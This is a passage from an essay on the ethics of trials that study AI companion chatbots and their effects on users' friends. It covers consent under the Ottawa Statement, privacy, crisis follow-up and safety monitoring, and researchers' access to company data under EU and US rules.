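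Requiring Ana's permission before Ben stops using the app wouldn't make sense. He could delete it without asking her, and such a rule would let any friend veto his choice. But his consent doesn't entitle researchers to collect private facts about Ana. They should ask her before surveying her, and avoid asking Ben for details about her that they don't need.

The Ottawa Statement, which Charles Weijer and colleagues published in 2012, gives the most useful guidance for trials that assign whole groups. It counts people as research participants if they are meant to receive the treatment, if researchers deliberately change their environment, or if researchers contact them to collect data or obtain their identifiable private information. Participants must consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement, which it may do only if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more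 than minimal risk.

In the school trial proposed earlier, the users who stop are clearly participants, and so are the non-users who answer surveys. The non-users who refuse to answer are a harder case. The researchers ask users to stop partly to see what happens to their friends, so they are arguably changing the non-users' environment on purpose. Even pupils who decline the survey can't avoid attending a school where many classmates have given up their companions. The committee would need to decide whether to waive consent for these pupils. A waiver seems reasonable if every user stops voluntarily and the researchers collect no information about the pupils who refused.

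Headteachers can give permission for their schools to take part, but under the Ottawa Statement this doesn't replace the consent of individual pupils. Depending on the pupils' age and the country, researchers may also need consent from parents. A parent's signature may not make participation voluntary for a 16-year-old who is in love with a chatbot. If possible, pupils should decide whether to take part before anyone knows which schools will have to stop using companions. Otherwise heavy users might refuse only in those schools, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

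A pupil who declines to take part may still appear in the friendship map, because other pupils can name them as a friend. Researchers can prevent this by leaving such pupils off the list of names that everyone chooses from. If one pupil in ten asked to be left off, and they had as many friends as anyone else, the map would lose 19% of friendships, since both friends have to be on the list. That would weaken the study, but pupils who refuse have a strong claim not to appear in its data.

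Inviting friends can also reveal secrets, since some people hide their romantic chatbots from their partners. If researchers told Ana they chose her because Ben has an AI companion, they would expose him. They could instead tell her that someone she knows is in a study of technology and relationships, though she might guess who. Surveying everyone in a school or workplace avoids this problem, because nobody can infer anything from an invitation.

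### Private conversations, withdrawal and crises

Companion chats often describe other people in detail. Lindsey Hall's boyfriend told ChatGPT that he wasn't proud of her, and he could have donated that conversation to researchers without her knowledge. Removing her name might not protect her identity if the chat mentioned her job, her town and a recent family quarrel.

For most spillover studies, researchers don't need to read such conversations. Software on the user's phone or the company's computers could record how long each conversation lasted, how often the chatbot took the user's side and whether it encouraged the user to see friends, then send researchers only those results. Researchers would still need to check the software's accuracy, perhaps using conversations from a small group of volunteers, with details about other people removed. Using software this way protects privacy but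 doesn't replace consent, which was also true when the Facebook researchers used software to avoid reading people's posts.

Asking someone to give up a companion can be riskier than hiding a few posts from them. Some Replika users were distressed when the company changed their companions, and people in a trial might also grieve. An ethics committee could reasonably decide that a two-week break from ChatGPT poses minimal risk to someone who uses it to write emails, but that a nine-month break poses more than minimal risk to someone who regards it as a partner.

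Researchers could exclude people at high risk, but they would then learn little about the users who might have the most to lose or gain. As a compromise, they could start with a short break for moderate users of companions, and include heavier users in later trials only if the first one causes no serious harm. Heavy users could also reduce their hours instead of stopping.

If participants get a bonus only for staying off a companion app, some may endure a miserable month to earn it. Researchers should instead pay them for answering surveys, let them resume using the app at any time without losing money, and keep those who resume in the analysis. More people will probably resume under this rule, which makes the effect of stopping harder to detect. Researchers should also make sure that each participant's companion and its record of past conversations will still be there when the study ends.

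Any large study of loneliness will include people in crisis. The last item on the PHQ-9 covers thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. If 2% of the 27,000 pupils in the school trial reported such thoughts, researchers would need to follow up with 540 pupils after a single survey. They need trained staff who can respond quickly, and they must tell pupils before the survey in which cases they would contact a parent or a doctor. Leaving out the item would reduce the workload, but it would not make those pupils safer.

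The response has to be equally good in every group. If only the pupils who gave up companions received calls from a counsellor, the trial would partly measure the effect of counselling. Some chatbots direct distressed users to crisis services, so pupils who stop using them may lose a source of help. The researchers should give every pupil contact details for these services at the start.

### Rules for a companion trial

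Opt-in consent should be the default for any trial that changes someone's companion or takes it away, and agreeing to a company's terms of service is not enough. Researchers can explain what might happen, including the chance of losing access, without revealing every hypothesis. When researchers study a change that a company is making anyway, they can't ask everyone's permission for the change, but they can still ask before linking its effects to private surveys or conversations.

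An outside committee should review the whole project, including the parts a company carries out, and have the power to stop it. This would close the gap Grimmelmann identified and prevent a repeat of Zurich, where the committee could only advise. The committee should include people who understand companion use, because someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may underestimate how much a user would miss it.

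A separate safety board should review the results during the trial, using rules set in advance, such as pausing the trial if severe distress becomes clearly more common in one group. Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and a board tests for a difference ten times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 19% chance of finding one at least once. Boards normally require stronger evidence at each check to reduce this risk, but for suicidal behaviour it may be better to accept more false alarms. The board should monitor friends as well as users, because a user could improve while a friend becomes exhausted.

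After the trial, researchers should tell participants what the study tested and which group they were in. In Relias Media's report, the psychologist Miguel Roig suggests this kind of debriefing for studies that can't ask for full consent beforehand. Facebook never debriefed the users in its experiment, and Hallinan and colleagues describe people trying in vain to find out whether they had been included. Researchers should also explain the study to friends who answered surveys, without revealing whether a particular person used a companion.

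Researchers should publish their plans before they start, including which harms they will measure, and commit to reporting the results whatever they are. Any agreement with a company should say that the company can't block publication. Otherwise, it could help with ten trials and allow only the two with favorable results to be published.

### Who can get data from companies

Companies hold most of the information about companion use, and outsiders have few ways to obtain it. The strongest legal right of access is in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including serious harm to mental wellbeing. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, and a national regulator decides whether each request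 is justified.

This right applies only to services that the European Commission has formally designated, which generally need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so small companion apps don't qualify. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, but the right doesn't apply until the Commission designates the service. Even then, a designation that covered only web search might exclude conversations about loneliness.

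Instagram and Snapchat may be more useful for studying spillovers. The Commission designated both in 2023, and both offer chatbots and hold data on friendships. Researchers could ask for anonymised records showing whether people message their friends less after those friends start using a chatbot. Similarity between friends would still complicate the results, and the companies could object that releasing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The law doesn't let researchers order a company to run a randomised trial.

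The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to provide information without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The answers go to the commission, not to researchers, and much of the material may stay confidential. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

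California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to publish its details. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish data from those reports.

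Those counts will be hard to interpret. A company could report more referrals because its users are more distressed, because it has more users, or because its software detects distress better. The reports also won't cover users' friends, so researchers will still have to ask friends like Ana how they are doing.
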